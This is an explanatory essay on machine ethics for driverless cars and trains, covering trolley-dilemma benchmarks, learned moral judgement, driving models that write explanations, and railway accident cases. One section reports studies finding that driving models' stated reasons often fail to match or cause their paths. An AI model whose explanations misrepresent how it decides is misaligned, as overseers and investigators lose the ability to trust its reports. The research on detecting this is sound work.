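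LaCroix calls it a category mistake to use moral dilemmas to test whether a program is ethical. Foot invented the tram case while writing about abortion, to compare people's reactions in a setting where they had fewer fixed opinions. Such a comparison can show at most that if people react in a certain way, a certain principle may explain their reactions. Dilemmas are designed to be hard, so they don't come with correct labels, unlike photographs of cats. A program that matches survey answers has matched public opinion, but LaCroix worries that companies will advertise the result as proof that their product is ethical.

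For example, most visitors to Moral Machine preferred to save the young, so a car that obeyed the German commission's ban on discriminating by age would score lower on a benchmark built from their answers than a car that broke the ban.

Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that survey data can measure public acceptance, and objects only when researchers present it as a measure of what is ethical.

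The claim that dilemmas have no right answer is too strong. Foot herself thought the tram driver should steer towards the one man, and in surveys a large majority say they would throw the switch. Almost everybody, including the German commission, would have a car hit a dog rather than a person. Testers could build a benchmark from cases on which the public, the experts and the law agree. It would catch a badly faulty program but would not distinguish between two competent ones, because those would differ only on the cases people argue about.

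In *Cake, Death, and Trolleys* (2018), Bjørgen, Dennis, Slavkovik and others proposed that certain types of dilemma could serve as benchmarks for an autonomous system's ethical performance. The proposal is easiest to defend if the benchmark tests whether a program follows the ethical theory its developers gave it. If the brakes fail with five people on the crossing and one on the pavement, a program told to minimise deaths should steer towards the one, while a program told never to redirect harm to a bystander should go straight on. A program that does the opposite of what it was told has a fault, whichever theory is true. LaCroix agrees that dilemmas could validate a program if people had already settled on the correct theory, but finding faults only requires that the developers have written down which theory they chose.

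LaCroix makes a similar complaint about the 2016 method that Dennis and colleagues tested on uncrewed aircraft. Designing an agent to pick the least unethical plan presupposes that somebody knows what makes one plan less unethical than another. The complaint applies to anyone who thinks the published proof shows that the aircraft behaves well, rather than only that it follows its ranking.

In the moral Turing test, a judge questions a person and a machine about moral matters without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The test is meant to avoid the need for right answers. Since people disagree about dilemmas, the machine may give any answer that a person might plausibly give.

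But passing the test shows only that the machine resembles people, who are often selfish or inconsistent. A machine that reasoned more carefully than most people might fail because it stood out. The test also rewards good conversation, and a car could discuss its duties to cyclists well and still drive too close to them. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' objection to judging robots by their justifications applies here too, since the persuasive reasons a machine gives may not be what caused its behaviour.

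A version better suited to vehicles would show judges anonymous recordings of human drivers and driverless cars passing the same stopped van, and ask which treated the cyclist worse. This would test what the car does, and a car could score better than the human drivers. The judges would still need a standard, so LaCroix's question of whose opinion the score measures would still apply. That question would be easier to answer for a cyclist's safety than for a choice between killing a doctor and killing an athlete.

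### Would a real car ever face one?

Many engineers have little patience with trolley cases. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) reports that engineers at X, a research division of Alphabet, thought somebody must already have made a mistake if a car ended up in one. Andrew Chatham, one of them, said that their cars had met nothing close to it in millions of miles. Ten years later, David Twohig, who used to work with Waymo, called the problem a myth. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, published in August 2026, his view is that a driverless car should in theory never reach a point where it cannot prevent the accident. The French motoring site added: "Vraiment?" (Really?)

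Twohig is right that earlier decisions usually matter more than the last one. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 5 m ahead of a car that brakes at 8 m/s². Leaving reaction time aside, at 8 m/s the car stops in 4 m and there is no dilemma. At 13 m/s it needs more than 10 m, so it must either swerve or hit the child at about 9 m/s. Slowing from 13 to 8 m/s along a 50 m row of parked vehicles would have delayed its passengers by less than three seconds. A trolley case begins after the car has chosen its speed, so it doesn't test whether the car would slow down beforehand, as a good driver would.

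Careful driving cannot prevent every dilemma, though. A car cannot stop another driver from crossing the centre line, and its own brakes may fail. Driving more slowly everywhere would make dilemmas rarer, but it would also delay everyone else, so that is an ethical choice too.

*Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) mentions a Waymo car that struck a child in January 2026. Driverless cars still hit people, but a collision is a dilemma only if every other option would also have harmed someone. In the Cruise crash, earlier braking would have avoided the pedestrian without a choice between harms. The accident record so far supports the engineers' view that most crashes come from errors in perception, prediction or priorities.

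The record is too short to show that dilemmas never happen. Defant gives 39,254 American road deaths in 2024, at a rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. If a true dilemma arose once in a billion miles, a fleet that had driven 50 million miles would have had only a 5% chance of meeting one. At that rate, there would still be about 3,300 dilemmas a year if every vehicle in the country were driverless. Nobody knows the real rate, but a few million miles without a dilemma, as in Chatham's case, are too few to show whether dilemmas are rare or impossible.

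Roff (2018) makes a more technical objection in *The folly of trolleys*. Roff expects driverless cars to rely on a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information. The car cannot determine the exact state of the road, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. A policy links the probabilities to actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting less than immediate ones. A person at a trolley switch, by contrast, makes one decision and knows exactly what will follow.

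Roff adds that a learning system would need to practise on hundreds or thousands of trolley cases. Engineers would have to reward it for the right choice, so they would already need to know which choice that was. More data about people's opinions would not help, partly because people choose inconsistently under risk. In the Allais paradox, for example, their choices between gambles cannot all maximise the same expected utility.

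This is a strong objection to using dilemmas as training data. It does not show that cars avoid the underlying moral question, because somebody still has to set the rewards. Roff agrees, and would rather examine the goals and trade-offs that engineers choose than ask whom the car should kill. Awad and colleagues reply to engineers with what they call the statistical trolley problem. They imagine two driving programs that both cut road deaths from 100 to 20:

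| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 |

Program A reduces deaths by about four-fifths among passengers and three-quarters among cyclists. Program B saves almost every passenger but only one cyclist. This choice can arise even if no single journey contains a dilemma. Awad and colleagues admit that Moral Machine answers do not solve it and offer them only as a starting point. The answers may not be suitable even for that, since a preference about two certain deaths doesn't necessarily show how people would divide millions of tiny risks.

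Trolley cases also assume that the car knows what is in front of it. *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* argues that perception and classification raise more pressing ethical issues than the choices in the Moral Machine. LaCroix cites the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car's software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or some other object, and it did not allow for jaywalkers. Leaving them out was an ethically important design decision, but a test that began with a correctly labelled pedestrian would not have revealed it.

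The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that vivid stories about killer cars make people overestimate the danger and could delay vehicles that are safer than human drivers. Awad and colleagues tested whether people who had already come across trolley cases thought worse of driverless cars, and whether seeing the cases for the first time changed people's attitudes. They found no statistical evidence of harm in either test.

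### Everyday cases and experts' reasons

In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) argue against relying on trolley-like dilemmas to find out how people judge driving, and they use ordinary traffic scenarios instead. According to NC State's *Ditching the Trolley Problem* (2023), a university announcement about their work, they had pilot-tested the scenarios to make sure people found them believable and easy to understand. They planned to collect judgements from thousands of people, use the data to create algorithms for driverless vehicles, and then test those algorithms.

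Unlike trolley cases, in which somebody always dies, realistic scenarios can measure what people think of a driver who follows too closely or hurries through a junction without hurting anyone. But LaCroix's objection would also apply to the planned algorithms, because people's answers to realistic scenarios are more relevant to driving but can still be wrong.

Milford and colleagues kept the trolley format but asked people to explain their answers. They interviewed 46 experts, of whom 33 had direct experience of developing automated vehicles and three worked for regulators. In the first case, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either crash and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details, such as by adding people or putting one pedestrian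 on the wrong side of the road, to find out what would change each expert's mind.

Thirteen experts did not change their opinion in either case, and eight changed it in both. Eight more changed it in only one, 11 wavered, and six avoided answering. The reasons they gave included:

- the number of lives (17 experts), sometimes on the practical ground that a single person's movements are easier to predict than a group's;
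- the rules of the road (10);
- who was responsible for the danger or had accepted the risk (10);
- how good or valuable to society the victims were (5);
- the protection of the car's occupants above all else (3).

The Moral Machine could not show why people chose as they did. Two people who both choose to steer away from a group count as agreeing, even if one wants to save lives and the other distrusts the software's predictions. Better prediction software might change the second person's answer but not the first's.

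Milford and colleagues acknowledge that the counts can't be used to rank the reasons, because each expert heard different follow-up questions. Another limitation is that most of the experts worked in Western countries. The responses of the six who avoided answering may be more informative than the researchers suggest. One pointed out that steering and braking are continuous, and another wanted the car to distribute risk according to several principles instead of choosing between two victims. Both were objecting to the question itself, much as Roff does.

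Suryana and colleagues also dropped the forced choice. Before showing 18 experts the case of a car stuck behind a cyclist, they asked what a vehicle should consider when planning any manoeuvre. The answers fell into 13 categories, from safety and obeying the law to courtesy, emissions, passenger comfort and local custom. Hardly any of these can appear in a trolley case, where only the deaths and the victims' identities are at stake.

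The experts also disagreed about what safety required in the cyclist's case. Some expected the car to stay behind because overtaking was risky, while others thought staying behind was the risk, since it would disrupt traffic and might make the cyclist uncomfortable. Ranking safety first would not have settled their disagreement, because they predicted different outcomes. Sensor data and traffic studies could help test those predictions, but no measurement can settle whether a young person's life should count for more than an old person's.

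Only one expert said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist, and that expert was also the only one with a background in the law on automated vehicles. The interviewers asked what the car would do next, and only some experts volunteered what it should do, so the answers don't show overwhelming support for crossing the double yellow line. The experts also made different assumptions about the car. Several expected a human driver to take over and overtake, which would be impossible in an empty robotaxi.

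The study therefore gives engineers a list of considerations and some idea of how they conflict, but no tested answer for the blocked lane. It also leaves out cyclists, who have the most to lose. The experts said that cyclists feel stressed when a car follows them closely, but the researchers did not ask cyclists whether they would rather the car stayed behind them or crossed the line to pass.

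## Can a vehicle learn moral judgement?

The planners described so far get their rankings, weights and limits from engineers. A vehicle could instead learn from examples which option to prefer, without anyone writing down the principle. Researchers have tried to teach programs this way using people's choices between crashes, corrections from a supervisor, and millions of short explanations of driving decisions.

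### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a numerical reward for each action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's choices shape the reward:

1. People compare two examples of how a car might behave and pick the one they think is more ethical.
2. A program called a reward model learns to score actions so that the ones people picked tend to score higher.
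3. Another program, the policy, practises choosing actions, and the reward model scores each choice.
4. The policy gradually shifts towards actions that score well.

For step 2, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts people will pick A about 73% of the time. If they pick A less often, training moves the scores closer together.

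Training a reward model on people's choices is attractive because people can often say which of two actions is worse without being able to say why. But the model copies whatever influenced those choices, including carelessness and prejudice.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this method to crashes. Their program is meant to take over from a car's ordinary software when braking cannot prevent a collision, and to choose whether to keep course, swerve left or swerve right. Its input is a list of 40 numbers describing the situation, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios in this form and used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

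In the utilitarian version, the correct answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. That meant swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The reward model, trained on human comparisons, supplied 70% of the reward, and a built-in safety score supplied the rest.

After two million practice steps, the program answered 17 of the 40 test scenarios correctly (42.5%). A program that always swerved left would have been right in half of the full set. Without human feedback in the training, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 90.3% is not a possible score on 40 scenarios. But accuracy during training with human feedback levelled off near 50%, so the feedback clearly lowered accuracy by a large amount.

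Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half of the scenarios, the program sacrificed the car's own occupants instead of minimising casualties. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice. In their view, the program had learned ethics "as humans live it" and not as philosophers define it.

Their own results cast doubt on this reading. The trained program never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, and a taste for heroism does not explain why it would avoid one side of the road. Mbrice and colleagues also suggest that the raters preferred inaction, which might explain why the program kept course but not why it swerved right. Elsewhere they write that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the raters' choices. If so, some of what the program learned was noise and did not reflect anyone's values.

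The study also had only two raters, both from a college population and without training in ethics. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two people cannot show whether a preference is widespread or a personal quirk.

The paper's "Kantian" version provides even less evidence about moral learning. Its correct answer was always to keep course, so a program could score perfectly by ignoring the scenario, and the researchers treat its success only as a check that the training software worked. The label is also doubtful. Kant forbade using people merely as a means, but a car that swerves away from five people and hits one is not using that person, because the five would have been just as safe if the other lane had been empty.

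Even the 90.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the 40 numbers include the count of pedestrians in each direction. A one-line program that picked the direction with the lowest count would match the utilitarian answers almost every time. Human feedback is more useful for judgements that nobody can reduce to a formula, but those have no agreed answers to test the program against.

### Learning from corrections

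A supervisor can also teach a program its reasons one at a time. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed combining reinforcement learning with John Horty's theory of reasons. Dargasz (2025) built and tested such an agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

In Horty's theory, a reason is a default rule that links a fact to an obligation. The obligation holds unless a reason with higher priority overrides it. A "moral judge", such as a group of people affected by the agent, watches the agent. If the agent neglects an obligation, the judge tells it which obligation it neglected and which fact gave rise to that obligation. The agent then adds the missing rule or, if it already had the rule but followed another, raises the rule's priority.

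A judge who saw a car waiting beside a smoking van could say the smoke was a reason to get away. The car would add this reason to its list and rank it above staying behind the solid line. One correction might be enough, and engineers could read the new rule. A reward model would probably need many comparisons to learn the same thing, and would store it as numbers that are hard to interpret.

Dargasz tested the idea in a simple grid world where a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. The robot can push people into the water as it crosses. People also sometimes fall in on their own, and drown unless the robot pulls them out. The judge was a program, which taught the robot to avoid pushing people, to rescue anyone in the water, and to put rescue first if the two duties conflicted.

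The robot learned exactly that. In 1,000 runs, it delivered every package and rescued somebody in all 631 runs in which anybody ended up in the water. In all 44 runs in which the duties conflicted, it pushed somebody off the bridge on its way to the rescue.

Dargasz compared it with an agent that had no list of reasons and maximised a weighted total of rewards for deliveries, rescues and not pushing. This agent also delivered every package, pushed nobody, and carried out a rescue in all 874 runs in which somebody fell in. It had learned that a drowning person could survive a short delay, so it waited for the person on the bridge to move. It had also learned where people fell in and went there beforehand, which explains its larger number of rescues but might not help it on a different map.

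The reason-based robot did worse when Dargasz added randomness. Each collision on the bridge had a 50% chance of knocking the person into the water, and anyone in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. In 1,000 runs that began with a conflict, the robot knocked someone into the water 456 times and arrived in time for 761 rescues. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it knocked someone into the water 450 times and arrived in time for 413 rescues.

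Dargasz argues that putting rescue first was still sound because the judge did not know the probabilities, but concedes that people may resent the last result. This defence is weaker for a car, which can usually make some estimate of the risks. Strict priorities between reasons are as crude as a strict ranking in a rulebook because they ignore how likely each harm is.

Another test suggests a risk in adding an ethical governor to finished driving software. The robot first learned a route over a bridge where a person always stood. Dargasz then switched on a filter that blocked any move likely to push a person off. The robot kept trying to enter the same bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. After training with the filter on, it took a second bridge and delivered every time. A governor that blocked a car from passing a van too closely could similarly leave the car stuck if its planner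 had never learned another way round.

### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Large language models learn from a great deal of human writing, much of which expresses moral opinions, so they might not need separate training in ethics. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), Takemoto gave ChatGPT and similar models the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas and looked for patterns in their answers.

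*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compared the human answers to the same dilemmas with those of models trained on different moral preferences. In early tests, the models often refused to choose because their developers had trained them to avoid such questions. Commercial models such as GPT-4o come with this safety training, so their answers partly reflect company policy. The researchers had to turn the website's instructions into written prompts, and a model's choice may depend on how a prompt describes the victims.

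A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car whose brakes have failed will hit somebody or something whatever its software does. LaCroix's objection to using dilemmas as benchmarks would apply even if a model always matched the human majority. Choosing between two written outcomes also requires no perception or steering, so models that drive are a better test of whether reasoning in words can guide a vehicle.

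### Driving models that write down their reasons

A vision-language-action model turns camera images into both text and driving commands. The best-documented examples are the Alpamayo models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how the first of them works:

1. The model receives recent images from four cameras, the car's movements over the past 1.6 seconds and a written instruction.
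2. Its language component writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why.
3. Its action component starts with a random sequence of steering and acceleration commands and refines it ten times. The result is a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

The action component draws on the language component's internal record rather than reading the explanation as a person would. That record covers the images as well as the text, so the action component can in principle plan a path from the images without using the explanation.

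NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes the largest version, which came out in August and has 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). NVIDIA trained it on about 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million explanations. It needs a data-centre processor, and developers mainly use it to train smaller models for cars. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has about 2 billion parameters in its language component and can run on a car's own computer.

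The newer models drive better in NVIDIA's simulator. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an overview from August 2026, the score rose from 0.73 for Alpamayo 1 to 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 1.50 for Alpamayo 2 Super, although the margins of error for the last two overlap. Experience on roads is still limited, and nothing comparable to Waymo's crash record exists for these models yet. The developers of the first version tested it in a car on city streets, and NVIDIA expected the first production cars with models derived from Alpamayo around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

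Writing explanations seems to have helped the first version. NVIDIA reports that it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a model that produced only a path, and had 35% fewer close encounters in simulation. But a car can also drive well without writing explanations. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a model with 68 million parameters that uses only a front camera and has no language component. After less than a day's training on public data, it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator.

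### Moral reasons or traffic reasons?

The written instruction for Alpamayo 1 describes it as "a driving assistant that generates safe and accurate actions" and calls for its reasoning and a path, but does not mention fairness, rights or how to share out risk. Jeon and colleagues found that the explanations were only 11 to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, or about one sentence. A typical explanation is that the car should stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, or move right because a truck is blocking the left of the lane.

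Such a sentence gives a cause and an action. It does not list the alternatives, estimate who would bear the risk of each, or explain why one person's claim outweighs another's. Stopping for a pedestrian is morally important, but the explanation treats the pedestrian like a truck or a speed bump. For the blocked lane, the model might write that the car should move left to pass a stopped van. A cyclist could not tell from that how much risk to them the car would accept.

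These models therefore reason about traffic and, in Moor's terms, are closer to implicit ethical agents, even though they produce sentences. Developers could train them on explanations that compare people's claims, but whoever wrote or approved those explanations would be making much the same choices as an engineer who sets the weights in a risk planner.

The models are also unreliable at judging causes, which any moral comparison would depend on. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) divides the things a car can see into three groups. For a car crossing a junction, a green light is active, because it is the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, because they would affect the car only if they stepped out. A parked vehicle off to one side is a distractor. A cyclist riding steadily beside a van would often be dormant, and a good driver leaves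 room in case that changes.

Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,285 questions of this kind. The best answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models trained for driving scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built on, so the training had apparently reduced their ability to explain what matters on a road.

### Do the stated reasons cause the action?

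The Andersons wanted a machine to justify its behaviour with the principles it had used. A driving model's explanation may not do this, because it can fit the model's action without having influenced it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that some derive both the text and the vehicle's path from the same images, without the path depending on the text.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually decides. Pavone directs NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles. When people rated the explanations of a leading driving model, better reasoning was not consistently accompanied by better driving paths.

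The most direct test is to change the explanation and see whether the car changes course. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images the same but replaced each model's explanation with one that called for a different action, such as moving right instead of left. To isolate the effect of the changed meaning, they subtracted the effect of rewording the explanation without changing its meaning. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

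Changing the meaning of the text moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by about half a metre on average, or 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, were affected more by whether there was any normal text at all than by what it said. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than rewording the original text.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited explanations matched the paths:

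| Model | Paths that ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (first set of scenes) | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA (second set) | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo 1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

Neither Alpamayo model did better than a coin toss. The test may underrate them because it uses only the path's endpoint. A car that moves slightly left around a truck and then follows the road to the right would count as contradicting itself. AutoVLA's left and right paths in the first set typically ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests turns and other large movements that are easier to classify.

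An explanation that matches a car's driving may have had little influence on it. Using recorded scenes, Manalu and colleagues found that AutoVLA's explanations usually match its paths but have little effect on them, while Alpamayo 1.5's often fail to match but do have some effect. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found the same contrast between ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 in a driving simulator. An investigator who checked only whether a car's explanation matched its behaviour could easily trust the wrong model.

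Manalu and colleagues also removed from the images the object that a model had given as its reason. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, so the text responded to what the cameras showed. But the path did not always match the new plan. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from moving right to moving left, while its path stayed almost the same.

One remedy is to train for faithfulness. Gammelli and Pavone's method improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing training for matching reasons to actions, and by 18% over training only for accurate paths. Another remedy is to compare the explanation with the path while the car is driving and distrust the plan if they disagree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines why this comparison is difficult. An explanation refers to things in the scene, such as yielding to a van, but the path is only a list of positions, so a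 checker would have to work out from the positions whether the car was yielding. Even then, it could only detect a mismatch, and AutoVLA would usually pass the check.

For now, these explanations are weaker evidence of why a car acted than the record from a rulebook or a symbolic agent, because the rules listed in that record actually select the plan.

### Is there time to reason?

Reported delays differ enormously with the hardware and software:

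| Model and computer | Time to produce a path | Distance covered at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1, in a test car | 99 milliseconds | 2 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge, on a car's computer | 160–190 milliseconds | 3–4 m |
| Alpamayo 1, on a small workstation | about 4 seconds | 80 m |

The first figure comes from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the developers' own paper, the second from NVIDIA and the third from Jeon and colleagues. On the workstation, Alpamayo 1 generated about ten tokens a second, so its one-sentence explanation took between one and two seconds. A 100-token comparison of the risks to a cyclist, a passenger and an oncoming driver would have taken about ten seconds. Faster computers shorten these times, but a longer argument still takes more time on the same computer.

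Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time by writing an explanation only when one is needed. That suits routine driving, but the situations that most need an explanation may also leave the least time to write it. In the Cruise crash, 0.78 seconds passed between the pedestrian's arrival in the taxi's lane and the impact. A 190-millisecond delay would have used about a quarter of that time.

Learned moral judgement can be fast. The Ethical Decision Head's policy needs only about 44,000 multiplications to choose an action, which takes a modern computer far less than a millisecond. It works like a reflex, with all the learning done beforehand and no reasons given at the time. Recognising the pedestrians and filling in the 40 numbers would take much longer than choosing.

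A car could also combine fast and slow reasoning. Jeon and colleagues note that developers often run a large reasoning model alongside a lightweight one, which makes the large model's long delay acceptable. The lightweight model could brake for a pedestrian at once, and the larger one could work out what to do next. Behind a stopped van, four seconds of reasoning would do almost no harm. A car that has stopped after a crash like Cruise's can also usually stay where it is while it works out whether somebody is underneath.

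## How do trains differ from cars?

A car behind a stopped van can choose between several paths, but a train has only one path at a time and does not choose it. This difference matters for the 2006 argument by Allen and colleagues, who asked how automated systems should work out "where to steer an out-of-control train", with five workers on one track and a child on the other. They also expected such dilemmas to become more likely as rail networks grew more complex.

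### Who chooses the track

Railways grade automation by which tasks the staff still do. UITP's *Automated metros*, from the international association of public transport operators, describes both ends of the scale, from a street tram to a train with no staff on board:

| Grade of Automation | How the train runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | The driver drives by sight, as on a street tram |
| 1 | The driver drives, but equipment can apply the brakes |
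| 2 | The train drives itself between stations while a driver watches the track |
| 3 | Nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant on board can take over |
| 4 | The train needs no staff on board (unattended train operation) |

A driverless train depends on three systems. Automatic train operation drives the train. Automatic train protection supervises the driving and brakes if the train goes too fast or nears the end of the stretch of track it has permission to use. Interlocking controls the routes. It sets and locks the points (the movable rails at a junction) before it lets a train proceed, and it never gives two trains conflicting routes.

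A driverless train can't choose its track, as the driver in Foot's example does. On a railway, the signalling system and the people who supervise it control the route. Even they can't normally change it at the last moment, because the interlocking locks the points as a train approaches, since points that move under a train can derail it. Foot's example is less far-fetched for street trams, some of which let the driver set the points.

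The interlocking rules out conflicting routes, so more junctions do not necessarily mean more dilemmas. A choice between two tracks with people on both arises mainly when a train is out of control. Allen and colleagues wrote about "automated systems", which could include the software that runs a network, and their question makes more sense when applied to that software than to the train.

### Stopping distances

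A vehicle that brakes steadily needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where v is its speed and a is its braking rate. Excluding reaction time, a train travelling at 160 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 990 m and 44 seconds to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m and less than two seconds. The train's higher speed makes its stopping distance about ten times as long, and its weaker braking multiplies that by eight.

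Suppose a sensor on the train detects a person 300 m ahead. If the train brakes at once, it will still be travelling at 134 km/h when it reaches them. It could stop within 300 m only if it were travelling at 88 km/h or less when it began braking.

Railways could run every train slowly enough to stop within the distance its driver can see. Instead, they fence the line and expect people to keep off it, which allows fast travel but puts most of the risk on anyone who strays onto the track. People made this ethical choice long before a train encounters someone on the line, so there is little left to decide when the train detects them.

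### Sudden braking, obstacles and fire

A driverless train can still choose when to brake and how hard. Suppose a metro train is travelling at 72 km/h with a person on the track 150 m ahead. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it hits them at 36 km/h. If it brakes at 1.3 m/s², it hits them at about 11 km/h, and slightly harder braking would avoid them. But the harder a train brakes, the more standing passengers fall. Engineers settle this trade-off beforehand by limiting the emergency braking rate. The rule is then to brake as hard as the limit allows whenever a collision threatens.

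The rule is less obviously right when the train's detector cannot reliably identify what is ahead. Suppose 200 passengers are standing, and an emergency stop gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken bone, or 0.2 broken bones on average. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the object ahead is a person whom the train would otherwise kill, carrying on causes 0.01 deaths on average. Braking is better if a death is worse than 20 broken bones, as most people would agree. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, a death would have to be worse than 2,000 broken bones for braking to be better. The rule would therefore be questionable if the detector gave many false alarms.

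In June 2009, a Washington metro train hit a stationary train and nine people died. Foresight Institute's *Moral Railroads* quotes a news report that investigators were asking why a computerised system had failed to halt the train, and why the train had not stopped when someone pressed the emergency brake. It argues that such crashes result from incompetence in design, management or maintenance and have nothing to do with machine ethics. This is a fair view of this crash, because nobody would have been worse off if the system had stopped the train earlier.

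When there is an obstacle on the line, the usual rule is that the driver sounds the horn and brakes, using the emergency brakes if the obstacle is close. In November 2004, a train travelling at about 160 km/h hit a car that had stopped on a level crossing at Ufton Nervet in England. The train derailed and seven people died, including both drivers. Even a train that could weigh its passengers' lives against the motorist's would have had no better option than braking. Replacing the crossing with a bridge eventually fixed the problem.

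Fire in a tunnel is different because stopping may be the most dangerous option. A train 1.5 km from the next station reaches it in 100 seconds at 15 m/s. If it stops in the tunnel and 600 passengers climb down at one a second, the last one leaves the train after ten minutes in the smoke. The usual rule is therefore to keep going to the next station or out of the tunnel.

That rule can conflict with others. In November 1996, a shuttle train carrying lorries caught fire in the Channel Tunnel. The plan for a fire was to drive out of the tunnel and deal with it there, but a warning light came on for a fault that might derail the train, and the driver was supposed to stop for that. The driver stopped and smoke surrounded the train, but everyone on board survived. The better choice depended on how likely the warning was to be false, how far away the exit was and how fast the fire was growing.

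Those are facts about one situation, so this looks like a good case for reasoning on the spot. In Cave and colleagues' terms, however, the decision was causally complex but not very morally complex, because everybody on the train shared both dangers. It would have been a moral conflict if driving on had taken the fire to a crowded platform.

A train may also lack the information to choose well. In Daegu, South Korea, in 2003, a second metro train pulled into a station where another was burning. Most of the 192 people who died were on the second train. A rule to continue to the next station is a bad one if that station is on fire, and only the control centre can see the fire.

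### The runaway cars at Commerce

A real case much like the trolley problem happened in California on 20 June 2003, and people made the decision. According to the NTSB's *Railroad Accident Brief*, the official investigation, railway workers at Montclair released the air brakes on 31 freight cars without setting the handbrakes. The cars weighed 3,881 tons in total and carried mostly timber. At 11:34 they rolled onto the main line towards Los Angeles. The dispatchers did not know the line ran downhill, and they expected the cars to stop by themselves.

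When the cars kept rolling, there were several places to send them:

| Route | Danger |
|---|---|
| A branch line | It crossed two tracks used by fast freight and passenger trains |
| Main track 1 (no diversion) | A passenger train was on the line ahead |
| Main track 2 | A head-on collision with a train carrying hazardous materials, including liquefied petroleum gas |
| Main track 3 | A head-on collision with a railway crew, with a fuel depot beyond |
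| House Track 4, a side track in the city of Commerce | The cars would probably derail, with houses nearby |

At 11:50 the chief dispatcher chose the side track: "We're gonna go into Track 4, there's no place else to go." The track was empty, and the railway's land was wide there, which left some room for a derailment. The cars reached up to 95 mph, and at 11:58, 28 of them derailed on a turnout with a 15 mph limit. Four cars hit houses. The derailment destroyed three homes and slightly injured 13 people, but nobody died.

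Accounts differ on whether the dispatchers knowingly put the neighbourhood at risk. In the Los Angeles Times' *Train's Speed at Issue*, officials of the Union Pacific railway said the dispatchers had believed the cars were moving slowly enough to take the turnout safely. The investigators wrote that the managers knew the cars would probably derail. The investigators' account is more reliable because it draws on interviews and recordings. However, the dispatchers did not receive the first speed estimate, 50 or 60 mph, until two minutes after the decision, so they may have expected a much gentler derailment.

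The dispatchers also failed to warn the local authorities. The mayor of Commerce, quoted in the Sun Journal, complained about this and said there was a railway yard less than a mile away with no residents. Some union members would have sent the cars into a yard at Santa Fe Springs, but the company replied that that yard contained fuel and hazardous materials.

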